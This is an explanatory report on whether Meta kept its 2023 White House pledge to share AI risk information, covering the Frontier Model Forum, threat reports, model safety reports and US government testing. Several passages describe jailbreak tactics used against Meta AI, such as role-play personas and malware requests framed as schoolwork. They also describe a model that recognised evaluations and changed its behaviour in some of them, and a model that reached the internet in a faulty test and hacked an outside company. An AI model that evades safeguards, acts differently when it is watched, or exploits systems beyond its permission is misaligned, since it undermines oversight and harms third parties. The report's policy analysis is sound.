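# Meta's 2023 White House pledge to share AI risk information with industry and government

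## What did Meta promise to share, and with whom?

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden met the leaders of seven AI companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the official White House document, lists eight commitments. Under safety, the companies agreed to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming) and to work toward sharing information about risks. Under security, they agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it) and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Under trust, they promised ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what their models can and cannot do, research on harms to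 society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Biden said that day that the commitments "are real, and they are concrete", as The Verge Today reported. The pledge on information sharing fits that description less well than most of the others. Its purpose is clear, since a trick that defeats the protections on one company's chatbot may also defeat a rival's, and a danger found in one company's newest model may appear in its competitors' models a few months later. But what Meta agreed to do depends on a few small words in the pledge.

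### The wording of the pledge

In the item's heading, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. The first is trust and safety risks. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for keeping fraud, harassment, child exploitation and other abuse off a service. The second is dangerous or emergent capabilities. The red-teaming commitment gives examples of dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons easier to develop, finding and exploiting software flaws, or a model copying itself. An emergent capability is one that appears in a model without its developers aiming for it. The third is attempts to circumvent the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help, which engineers often call jailbreaks.

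Attempts to get round safeguards are harder for Meta to monitor than for a company that runs its models only on its own servers, because Meta releases the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, pointed out that nobody can then prevent a user from adjusting the weights and removing Meta's protections. The user doesn't need a cleverly worded request and can do this on their own computer. Meta can watch for such attempts on the services it runs itself, but not on downloaded copies.

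"Work toward" is the weakest opening in the list. The other headings begin with verbs such as "commit to", "invest in" and "publicly report", and only this one promises just progress toward a goal. A company that had started talks about sharing but had not yet shared anything could fairly claim to be working toward it.

Only one of the four sentences under the heading contains a firm duty to do something identifiable. In it, the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" in which they can develop and adopt common standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The pledge's example of such a standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The duty therefore concerns standards, such as an agreed method of red-teaming, not information about particular dangers. The next sentence covers risk information, but it says only that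 the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get round safeguards. Meta could belong to a forum for years without passing on a single finding, and it would not breach that sentence.

The companies "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". The commitment to engage is firm, but "as appropriate" lets each company decide what that requires. The engagement is also part of "this work", which mainly means the work on standards. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, complained that the wording confined civil society to consultations at the companies' discretion. Their complaint also applies to governments, since the same qualifier covers them.

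The White House's fact sheet for the event, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), states the pledge more bluntly. In it, the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments", as well as with civil society and academics. It omits "work toward", "as appropriate" and the forum. But it also omits dangerous capabilities, which the official list expressly covers. Its topic is managing AI risks, and its examples are best practices, attempts to circumvent safeguards and technical collaboration, so a company could meet much of the commitment by exchanging sensible advice.

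The blunt version was hardly a mistake, since the White House repeated it that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Where the two July documents differ, the official list is better evidence of what Meta agreed to, because it sets out the commitments themselves, while the fact sheet summarizes them. The fact sheet is still good evidence of what the White House told the public it had obtained.

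### A narrow reading and a broad one

Commentators at the time interpreted the pledge differently. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treated the forum as the way to fulfil the pledge, writing that the companies would improve information sharing by establishing a mechanism for developing common standards. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought the companies had made a more substantial promise to share with each other their safety practices and their findings on how malicious users get round safeguards. They also thought the White House's endorsement might ease an old worry that antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate on safety.

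On the narrow reading, Meta promised to join a suitable forum. It would keep the pledge by joining an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, sending staff to the meetings, and helping to write common guidance on red-teaming, even if nobody at Meta ever told a competitor or an official about a danger in a Meta model. This reading is based on the one sentence in which the companies "commit" to a specific act.

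On the broad reading, Meta promised to share information about risks with both other companies and governments. Suppose Meta's testers find a string of odd characters that makes one of its models explain how to grow a pathogen, which it normally refuses to do, and the same string works on two rival models. Meta would meet the broad reading by sending the string and its test results to the safety teams at both rivals and warning a government body that tests AI models. Warning only the rivals would satisfy half of the pledge, because its heading covers both companies and governments.

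There is good reason not to count publishing the finding for everyone as sharing under this pledge, because the companies made a separate commitment to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. If those reports also fulfilled the information-sharing pledge, that pledge would add little beyond the forum. The public-reporting commitment also lets companies withhold results from tests for dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible. Those are the results that another company's safety team, or a government, would most need to see, and the information-sharing pledge is the natural channel for them. The broad reading therefore calls for non-public sharing, which means passing risk information to chosen recipients beyond what the company publishes for everyone.

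It can also be argued that publishing a report fulfills the pledge, since the pledge never uses the word "non-public" and a published report reaches companies and governments along with everyone else. Meta has claimed to have fulfilled the pledge by publicly releasing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, according to the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). That claim fits the fact sheet, which counts best practices as information, better than it fits a list of commitments with a separate item for public reporting.

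The same study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues, offers a more exact version of the broad test. It divides the pledge into four parts: sharing with companies, sharing with governments, joining a forum for standards, and having a forum that handles risk information. The researchers counted sharing with companies or governments only if the information was not public and the main aim was safety, which excluded exchanges within a commercial partnership. They counted a forum as handling risk information only if it restricted who could join and what members did with the material. Sharing with governments also required a sustained channel and some initiative from the company, which ruled out Senate testimony.

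The pledge states none of these conditions explicitly, but most are fair inferences from it. The requirement for a sustained channel is the most debatable, because one well-timed warning to a government could be more useful than years of routine meetings.

Even on the broad reading, Meta pledged only to "work toward" sharing, and it would have been unreasonable to expect competitors to have a working exchange of sensitive findings in the summer of 2023. More than three years later, that wording is a much weaker excuse, because the work should have led to some sharing by now.

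### Which models the pledge covers

Where commitments in the official list mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of systems that a new model would have to surpass. They did not include a Meta model, although Meta had already released LLaMA and LLaMA 2. A new Meta model would therefore be covered only if it surpassed the best models its competitors had released.

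This test is stricter than the usual definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best of its time. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) gives the British government's definition from that autumn, which includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A Meta model exactly as capable as GPT-4 would have met that definition but fallen outside the White House pledge. It is also unclear whether "current" sets the bar at the July 2023 level or lets it rise with the industry. The named examples suggest a fixed bar, which leading models passed long ago.

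In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses a different threshold, which is the most advanced model the committing company had itself produced. Under that threshold, Meta's next model would have qualified just by being more advanced than LLaMA 2. The September text also adds that sharing through the forum must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The September announcement concerns the eight new companies, and neither of that month's documents indicates that the first seven adopted the new text. It is therefore safer to hold Meta to the July wording, although Wang and colleagues describe the change of threshold as a modification of the commitments' scope.

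The scope limit may matter less for information sharing than for the other commitments. Kahn wrote that the commitments applied only to models beyond the existing state of the art. That is right for the commitments on red-teaming, weights, outside reporting of flaws, AI-generated content and public reports, which all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The information-sharing pledge has no such phrase and mentions no particular model. Read literally, it is not restricted by the scope clause, so it would cover a serious jailbreak of LLaMA 2 even though stronger models existed.

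The pledge's heading, which includes trust and safety risks and attempts to circumvent safeguards, is not limited to the most advanced systems. The phrases "frontier AI safety" and "frontier capabilities" could suggest that the drafters had only those systems in mind, but they describe the work of the forum.

### How long it lasts and who enforces it

Meta accepted no deadline and no duty to report on its progress. The White House appointed nobody to check compliance and stated no penalty for a company that shared nothing. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reporters O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted the lack of detail about who would hold the companies accountable. Morar and Trivedi wanted target dates, interim reports and independent audits, none of which are in the list of commitments.

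The administration did not really dispute the point. In NPR's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" of the federal government and added that legislation was necessary. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said the government would need legislation to give it the regulatory authority to hold companies accountable.

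The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), in *Biden administration secures commitment leading AI developers*, concluded that probably nobody could enforce the commitments directly, since they were neither statute nor regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might enforce them indirectly, because it can act against unfair and deceptive practices and has treated broken public promises as such. That looks difficult for this pledge, because the agency would have to show that Meta had failed even to work toward sharing, and Meta could easily respond by pointing to membership of a forum.

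Public shaming is the only sanction Kahn could find, and it depends on somebody knowing what happened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done, except under the commitment on public reporting. Meta could warn Google or a federal agency about a dangerous capability and never mention it in public, and it might not be free to do so if the other party had a say. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker sign of a broken promise here than it would be for a promise to publish. Still, Meta could say that it shares such information, and through what channel, without revealing any of it.

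The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues were similar enough. It is debatable whether the laws that now require some reports to governments qualify. Meta (2023) referred to the commitments in the statement of its safety policies prepared for that year's UK AI Safety Summit.

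Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order was separate from the companies' promises, and Wang and colleagues note that rescinding it did not undo them. Anthropic deleted the commitments from its website in early 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

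## What has Meta shared with other companies and with the public?

By the end of July 2023, four of the seven companies that had made the commitments (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. The forum was an obvious place to carry out the pledge. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies and governments. They intended to follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a flaw normally warns the maker privately before telling the public.

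Meta was not a founder, and the founders did not say why in their announcement. They opened membership to companies whose models were more capable than the most advanced ones at the time. A strict reading of that test would have excluded Meta, because LLaMA 2 was less capable than GPT-4.

Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, together with Amazon, ten months after the pledge. The forum wrote that both companies had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and had a record of making safety part of the work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the focus would be on "identifying and sharing best practices". That is close to the one firm duty in the pledge, to establish or join a forum for common standards, which Meta met by joining. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists Polina Zvyagina, Meta's director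 of AI policy and governance, as a board member.

### The March 2025 agreement

Joining the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) did not at first give Meta an agreed way to share sensitive findings with rivals. Competitors may hesitate to share such findings for reasons that include antitrust law, trade secrets and how a rival might use them. The FMF spent about a year working out the scope of sharing and the legal protections for it with its members' experts and lawyers. The FMF's *FMF Information Sharing* gives 28 March 2025, twenty months after the pledge, as the date it announced that every member had signed an agreement.

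The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. A jailbreak is one example, and so is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A member might pass on the web addresses that a hacking group uses when it tries to steal model weights.
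- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon.

The FMF agreement includes two of the pledge's three subjects almost unchanged, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It mostly omits the third, trust and safety risks. The FMF aimed the agreement at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and similar dangers to the public, so a new kind of AI-assisted romance fraud would probably fall outside it.

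Only members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) receive the information. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of the pledge's original signatories except Inflection. Sharing is voluntary, so a member may contribute nothing. Recipients may use the material only for safety and security purposes, which the FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists under nine headings. If Meta's testers found a jailbreak that also worked on Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic could use it to build a test, train Claude to refuse such requests, or improve its misuse detection. It could not use what it learned about the abilities of Meta's model to plan a competing product.

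The legal worry remains. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

### What the members have exchanged

The first exchanges the FMF describes were modest and came before the agreement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had published reports on hostile uses of its models. The FMF arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

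The Frontier Model Forum gave a fuller account on 16 February 2026 in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that its members had "successfully shared" information in the three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

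If that is accurate, competitors are now doing much of what the pledge, read broadly, calls for, at least among themselves. But the evidence is thin. The FMF, an industry body describing its own members' work, gave no count of exchanges and no example of a flaw that a member had fixed as a result. Its annual report describes the agreement but no exchange under it. Meserole's testimony confirms that all six members are parties to the agreement and that the FMF runs a private channel, but adds no cases.

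None of these accounts attributes a contribution to Meta by name. The May 2026 brief comes closest by listing Meta among the six companies that took part in the pilot, but Meta might have mainly received information rather than shared it.

The FMF doesn't credit Meta individually, but this is weak evidence against the company. The FMF doesn't credit Amazon, Google or Microsoft individually either, and it names Anthropic and OpenAI only for material that they published anyway. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to share a jailbreak of its own model, which exposes a weakness. Still, the FMF could publish the number of contributions from each member without revealing their contents. Meta's most recent public description of its own sharing, in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), is vague. Meta mentions the FMF there as a body that develops standards. It separately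 claims to share information with industry and government partners "across a variety of threats", but doesn't name a channel.

### The adversarial threat reports

That document belongs to a series in which Meta describes deceptive or hostile networks that it has removed from its platforms. Meta (2026) lists publications of this kind going back to September 2017, almost six years before the pledge. Meta published eleven numbered reports from August 2023 to August 2026, but the pace slowed. It published quarterly until May 2025, then covered the second and third quarters in a single report that December. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) announced a change to two reports a year, which Meta said would allow deeper analysis. The next report came out on 11 March 2026, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the latest came out that August.

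Meta began publishing threat reports before the pledge and would very likely have continued without it. This matters when the reports are offered as evidence that Meta kept its promise. Wang and colleagues argued in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies should make clear whether they had done anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments.

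The August 2026 report has a good deal to say about generative AI. Much of it concerns what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. Every such network in the report used generative AI in some way that Meta could identify. Three of them show the range:

| Network | What Meta removed | What the operators used AI for |
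|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire operation based in Israel, with targets in France, Britain, Iran and elsewhere | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts | Writing large numbers of relevant comments, so that the main accounts looked popular |
| Russian operation behind an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute" | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages, 8 Instagram accounts | Creating photos, videos and written backgrounds for people who did not exist |
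| Operation by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | Making videos of invented people that matched their generated profile photos |

Meta concluded that AI had become a nearly standard tool for these groups and made their work cheaper and faster, but had not let them escape detection. Its investigators found the networks through patterns of behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to disguise even when the text and pictures are convincing. However, Meta can only describe the networks it caught, so its report would not include any that AI had helped to stay hidden. The Burke network spent about $6,400 on advertising and had only a few hundred followers, while the Israeli one had about 248,000 followers on Instagram, but Meta did not estimate how many people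 either of them convinced.

Meta also uses the report to share threat indicators, the technical traces that let others recognise the same operators. It put the indicators for the Burke network in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The network also operated on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X, so those companies' security teams could search for the same traces. Meta listed the web domains of another Russian campaign in the report itself.

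Besides publishing, Meta exchanges information about scams privately, and the record of this exchange is better than anything the FMF has released. Meta wrote that it trades information with more than 95 partners through its own ThreatExchange and the Global Signal Exchange, and that this led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of scam links, accounts and other items. Fraud is a trust and safety risk, and scammers now use AI at every stage of their work, so Meta could reasonably count this exchange toward the pledge's first subject. Counting it toward the other two would be a stretch, because a scam link doesn't show what a Meta model can do or how someone got past its safeguards.

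The Israeli case is closer to what the pledge was meant to cover. The operators had connected their fake accounts to an outside AI platform, which produced the comments automatically. In its account of the operation, Meta does not name the platform or mention warning the company that runs it. Such a warning would have been a simple and useful example of one company telling another about misuse of its model.

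### What Meta has published about its own models

The threat reports began as a response to abuse of Facebook and Instagram, which is still the subject of most of the August 2026 report. The part on Meta's own models is recent. Meta added a section on AI when it redesigned the series in December 2025, but that section's coverage of Meta's own models was mainly about defences. It described tools such as Llama Guard, which checks prompts and answers for unsafe content and which Meta has released for others to use.

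In August 2026 Meta described how people had tried to misuse Meta AI, its chatbot, for hacking. It took about a month of prompts that an automated filter had flagged as risky and sorted them by what the user wanted. Nearly 92% involved exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. About 15% asked for remote access trojans, programs that give an attacker control of someone else's computer. Only 1% asked for ways to avoid detection. Meta inferred that most of these users were still assembling tools and not yet carrying out attacks. That may be right, but a filter that recognises exploit code more easily than fraudulent emails would produce a similar pattern, and Meta acknowledged that its results depended on where and how it looked.

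Meta also described how users tried to jailbreak the chatbot. Some told it to play invented characters such as "DarkForge-X" and, when it refused, tried one trick after another in the same session. Others presented requests for malware as schoolwork or as practice for a cybersecurity competition. Many had little technical skill. One user had the chatbot make fake Meta security alerts more believable, and another brought hundreds of lines of working malware and asked for help understanding it. Attempts to circumvent safeguards are one of the pledge's three subjects, but Meta published this information in summary and did not report how often the attempts succeeded.

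Meta shares more risk information in the safety reports it now issues with its models. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, came out in April 2026. Meta judged that Muse Spark, before safeguards were added, probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons in the company's own risk framework. Meta also reported that an attacking AI model that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its chatbot before launch. Meta published a second report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, in July.

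These disclosures are frank, and a rival can learn from them that patient, adaptive attacks deserve attention. But the rival would need the attacks themselves to fix its own model. Such attacks fall in the first category of the FMF agreement, though it is not publicly known whether Meta shared them under it.

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security firm Meta had hired, had set up the test incorrectly, which let the model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. Meta promised a report. Later that month, it referred readers of its threat report to its findings, but in the threat report itself it wrote only that the model had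 been able to "interact with a real website".

Irregular said the cause was a problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. One supplier's mistake had therefore affected at least two members of the FMF, and competitors have a strong reason to warn each other privately about such faults. ABC News did not report whether either company had warned the other.

### Does publication count?

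In 2023, Meta held that publishing material about its models fulfilled the pledge. In its October submission for the UK AI Safety Summit, Meta quoted the pledge's heading and listed what it had released with Llama 2: a launch page, a guide for developers, a licence with a list of forbidden uses, a research paper, and a model card, which is a short technical description of a model and its test results. It also mentioned new explanatory documents for its latest AI products. Meta wrote that it wanted to help developers, researchers and policymakers understand what the models could and could not do. The list included no private warnings to other companies or governments.

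The items vary in value as evidence. The research paper is the best of them, because it describes the attacks that Meta's testers tried, such as role play, deliberate misspellings and prompts in languages other than English. The licence lists what Meta forbids users to do, which is hardly information about risk. The submission is very brief on the most serious subject, whether Meta's models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta had tested for this and reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Meta had also released Llama 2 before it made the pledge, so most of the items would have existed without it.

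There is still a serious case for openness. A published paper reaches universities, small companies and governments everywhere, while the FMF's agreement serves six large firms. Releasing the model openly goes further, because outsiders can run their own tests instead of relying on Meta's results. They can't check the FMF's private exchanges that way. Meta also argued that thousands of contributors would find risks faster than a company working alone.

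Wang and colleagues gave no credit for publication alone. To earn credit, Meta had to give public evidence that it had shared confidential material, but it did not have to reveal the material itself. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three months before the FMF agreement, so they could not have counted that agreement in Meta's favor.

Those who say publishing isn't enough have the stronger argument, mainly because publication is the wrong way to share the most dangerous findings. If Meta published a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, attackers would have it as soon as defenders did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) appear to agree. The FMF's annual report describes a March 2025 brief, reflecting members' preliminary thinking, that divides the results of biological safety tests into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts,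 and those a company should keep to itself. Meta was a member by then, and a company that accepts that some results should go only to trusted experts can't easily argue that publishing covers everything it should share.

Meta's own practice has since also weakened the case for openness. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, as it had for earlier models, though it hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama* adds that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. Meta now publishes far more about the dangers of its models than it did in 2023, but outsiders cannot download Muse Spark to check the results.

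## What has Meta told governments?

Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, so officials can no longer download its best model and test it themselves. This made Meta's dealings with governments more important. A company can inform a government about AI risks by joining a group that officials convene, letting officials examine its models or unpublished results, or filing reports required by law. Meta joined the main US group early. There is no public sign that it has signed an agreement to let the US government test its models, although in June 2026 it said it hoped to. Any incident reports it has filed under the newer laws would normally be confidential.

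### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society organisations. Meta was among the first members, as were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. NIST convened the group to help it write guidance on subjects such as red-teaming, testing for dangerous capabilities and labelling AI-generated content.

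Joining the Consortium counts toward the pledge's promise to engage with governments on standards. A Meta engineer who knows how persistent attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards can help NIST design a better test, and officials will learn from that work. But the Consortium is a poor place to disclose a new jailbreak, because competitors and many organisations with no need to know would also hear about it. Members also did not have to hand over models or test results. Meta's contributions are not public, so its membership is good evidence that it worked on standards but weak evidence that it warned officials about any particular danger.

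### The testing agreements

Officials learn more from voluntary testing agreements, which let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within NIST, examine a company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

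The Commerce Department announced the next agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow evaluations before a model's public release, further assessments afterwards, and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios called the new interest in testing a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

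On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a second voluntary process, under which developers can offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before release. Press accounts differ on what "release" means here. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) puts the review before a company gives the model to trusted partners, while Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) puts it before the public launch. Companies often let selected customers use a model before launch, so the earlier review would let officials examine it before any outsider had it.

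Officials had 60 days to work out the details, including which models would qualify. Forlini reported that the order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore legally decline to take part.

### The pressure on Meta in June 2026

Three weeks after the order, the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta in confidential emails to submit its models for review. Reuters summarised the story on 23 June, saying that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the request and described Meta as the only major US developer without an agreement. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described the talks between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department as tense.

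Meta told Reuters that it shared the administration's goal of secure frontier AI and was working through the details, adding that "we hope to sign the agreement soon". Meta was in effect admitting that it had not yet signed, which is better evidence than the anonymous accounts.

Meta did not say what the remaining details were. It may have worried about what officials would do with early access. That same month the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Forlini writes that this effectively took two of them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. But the government could impose export controls on Meta with or without a testing agreement, so staying out would have given Meta little protection.

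Whatever the reason, Meta was late to reach a testing agreement. Five companies had already signed one, and Meta had promised almost three years earlier to work toward sharing risk information with governments. Four of the five had made the same promise on the same day in 2023. The fifth, xAI, did not make the White House commitments in July or September 2023.

### What officials gain from early access

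A model card or safety report contains the tests a company chose to run and the results it chose to publish. Meta's reports are detailed, but they leave out things a government tester would want. In its July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached its "high risk" level for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". An official who wants to check that conclusion needs to know how the safeguards work, and Meta withheld the full details because publishing them would weaken the protection. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of a public report, but it doesn't apply to a confidential briefing for CAISI.

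Meta also tested a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can use such a version to see how much a model could help someone who had bypassed its safeguards, and they don't need to find a jailbreak first. Customers don't receive this version, but a testing agreement could give officials access to it.

Another reason for independent testing is that models sometimes recognise tests. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested the first Muse Spark and found that it showed more awareness of being evaluated than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. Most of the affected tests came from outside Meta and used publicly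 available material, which the model might have seen in training. Models are less likely to recognise unpublished tests, which government testers can write. Apollo's involvement suggests that Meta had no general objection to outside testing.

OpenAI gave an example in September 2025. CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two security flaws that OpenAI did not know about and so could not have disclosed in a model card. They combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

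Defenders of open models can fairly reply that officials can run a downloaded model for as long as they like, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and publish what they find without asking the developer. CAISI published an evaluation of technology from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights, without needing a testing agreement with the company. When Meta released the weights of its leading Llama models, US officials could examine them in the same way, and in some respects more thoroughly than a rival's closed model.

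But testing after release comes too late to influence the release, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights what Meta's own testers found. The reply no longer applies to Meta's strongest models either, although Meta has opened a smaller Muse model with 30 billion parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

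### What happened after June

By early July the administration was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies for the release of advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On 9 July Meta published its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, after working closely with the government, and Google said on 21 July that officials had received one of its cybersecurity models before release. Forlini listed the OpenAI and Google cases, along with the work on Anthropic's models, as examples of government reviews, but did not include one from Meta. Meta let a small set of external users try Muse Spark 1.1 before the launch but did not identify them in its account of the release decision.

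Meta attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August about the draft review framework, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies. The White House had decided to show the framework only to selected companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Officials finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what information Meta would have to provide if it took part. Its attendance in August is evidence that it discussed the plan, but not that it gave the government a model.

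The administration also told developers that the planned testing would exclude open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Reuters reported. That would exempt the models Meta is best known for, but not Muse Spark while Meta keeps its weights private. A later model might be exempt if Meta released its weights, but that depends on the wording of the unpublished framework.

As of early December 2026, no signed agreement between Meta and CAISI has come to light. The last direct evidence is Meta's statement on 23 June that it hoped to sign soon. Meta may have signed since then without an announcement, because neither side has to publicise an agreement. But both had reasons to announce one, since the Commerce Department had publicised the agreements with Meta's competitors and Meta had just appeared in the news as the last holdout.

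It is also unclear whether officials tested the models that Meta released that autumn. On 12 October the company introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models. They would be natural candidates for government review, but the process is voluntary, so a review may not have taken place. Constantin adds that Meta had not said whether it would release Muse Wonder's weights.

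In between, Meta made another promise at the White House when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a voluntary accord with Trump and leaders of other AI companies on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, so Meta helped create the accord as well as signing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Zuckerberg emphasised internal risk reviews and outside audits, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

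Under those steps, the audit findings go to a company's own directors. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. If the companies reported their findings to that committee, the information could reach the government. Otherwise, the accord adds more to Meta's internal oversight than to what Meta tells officials about risks.

### Reports that the law requires

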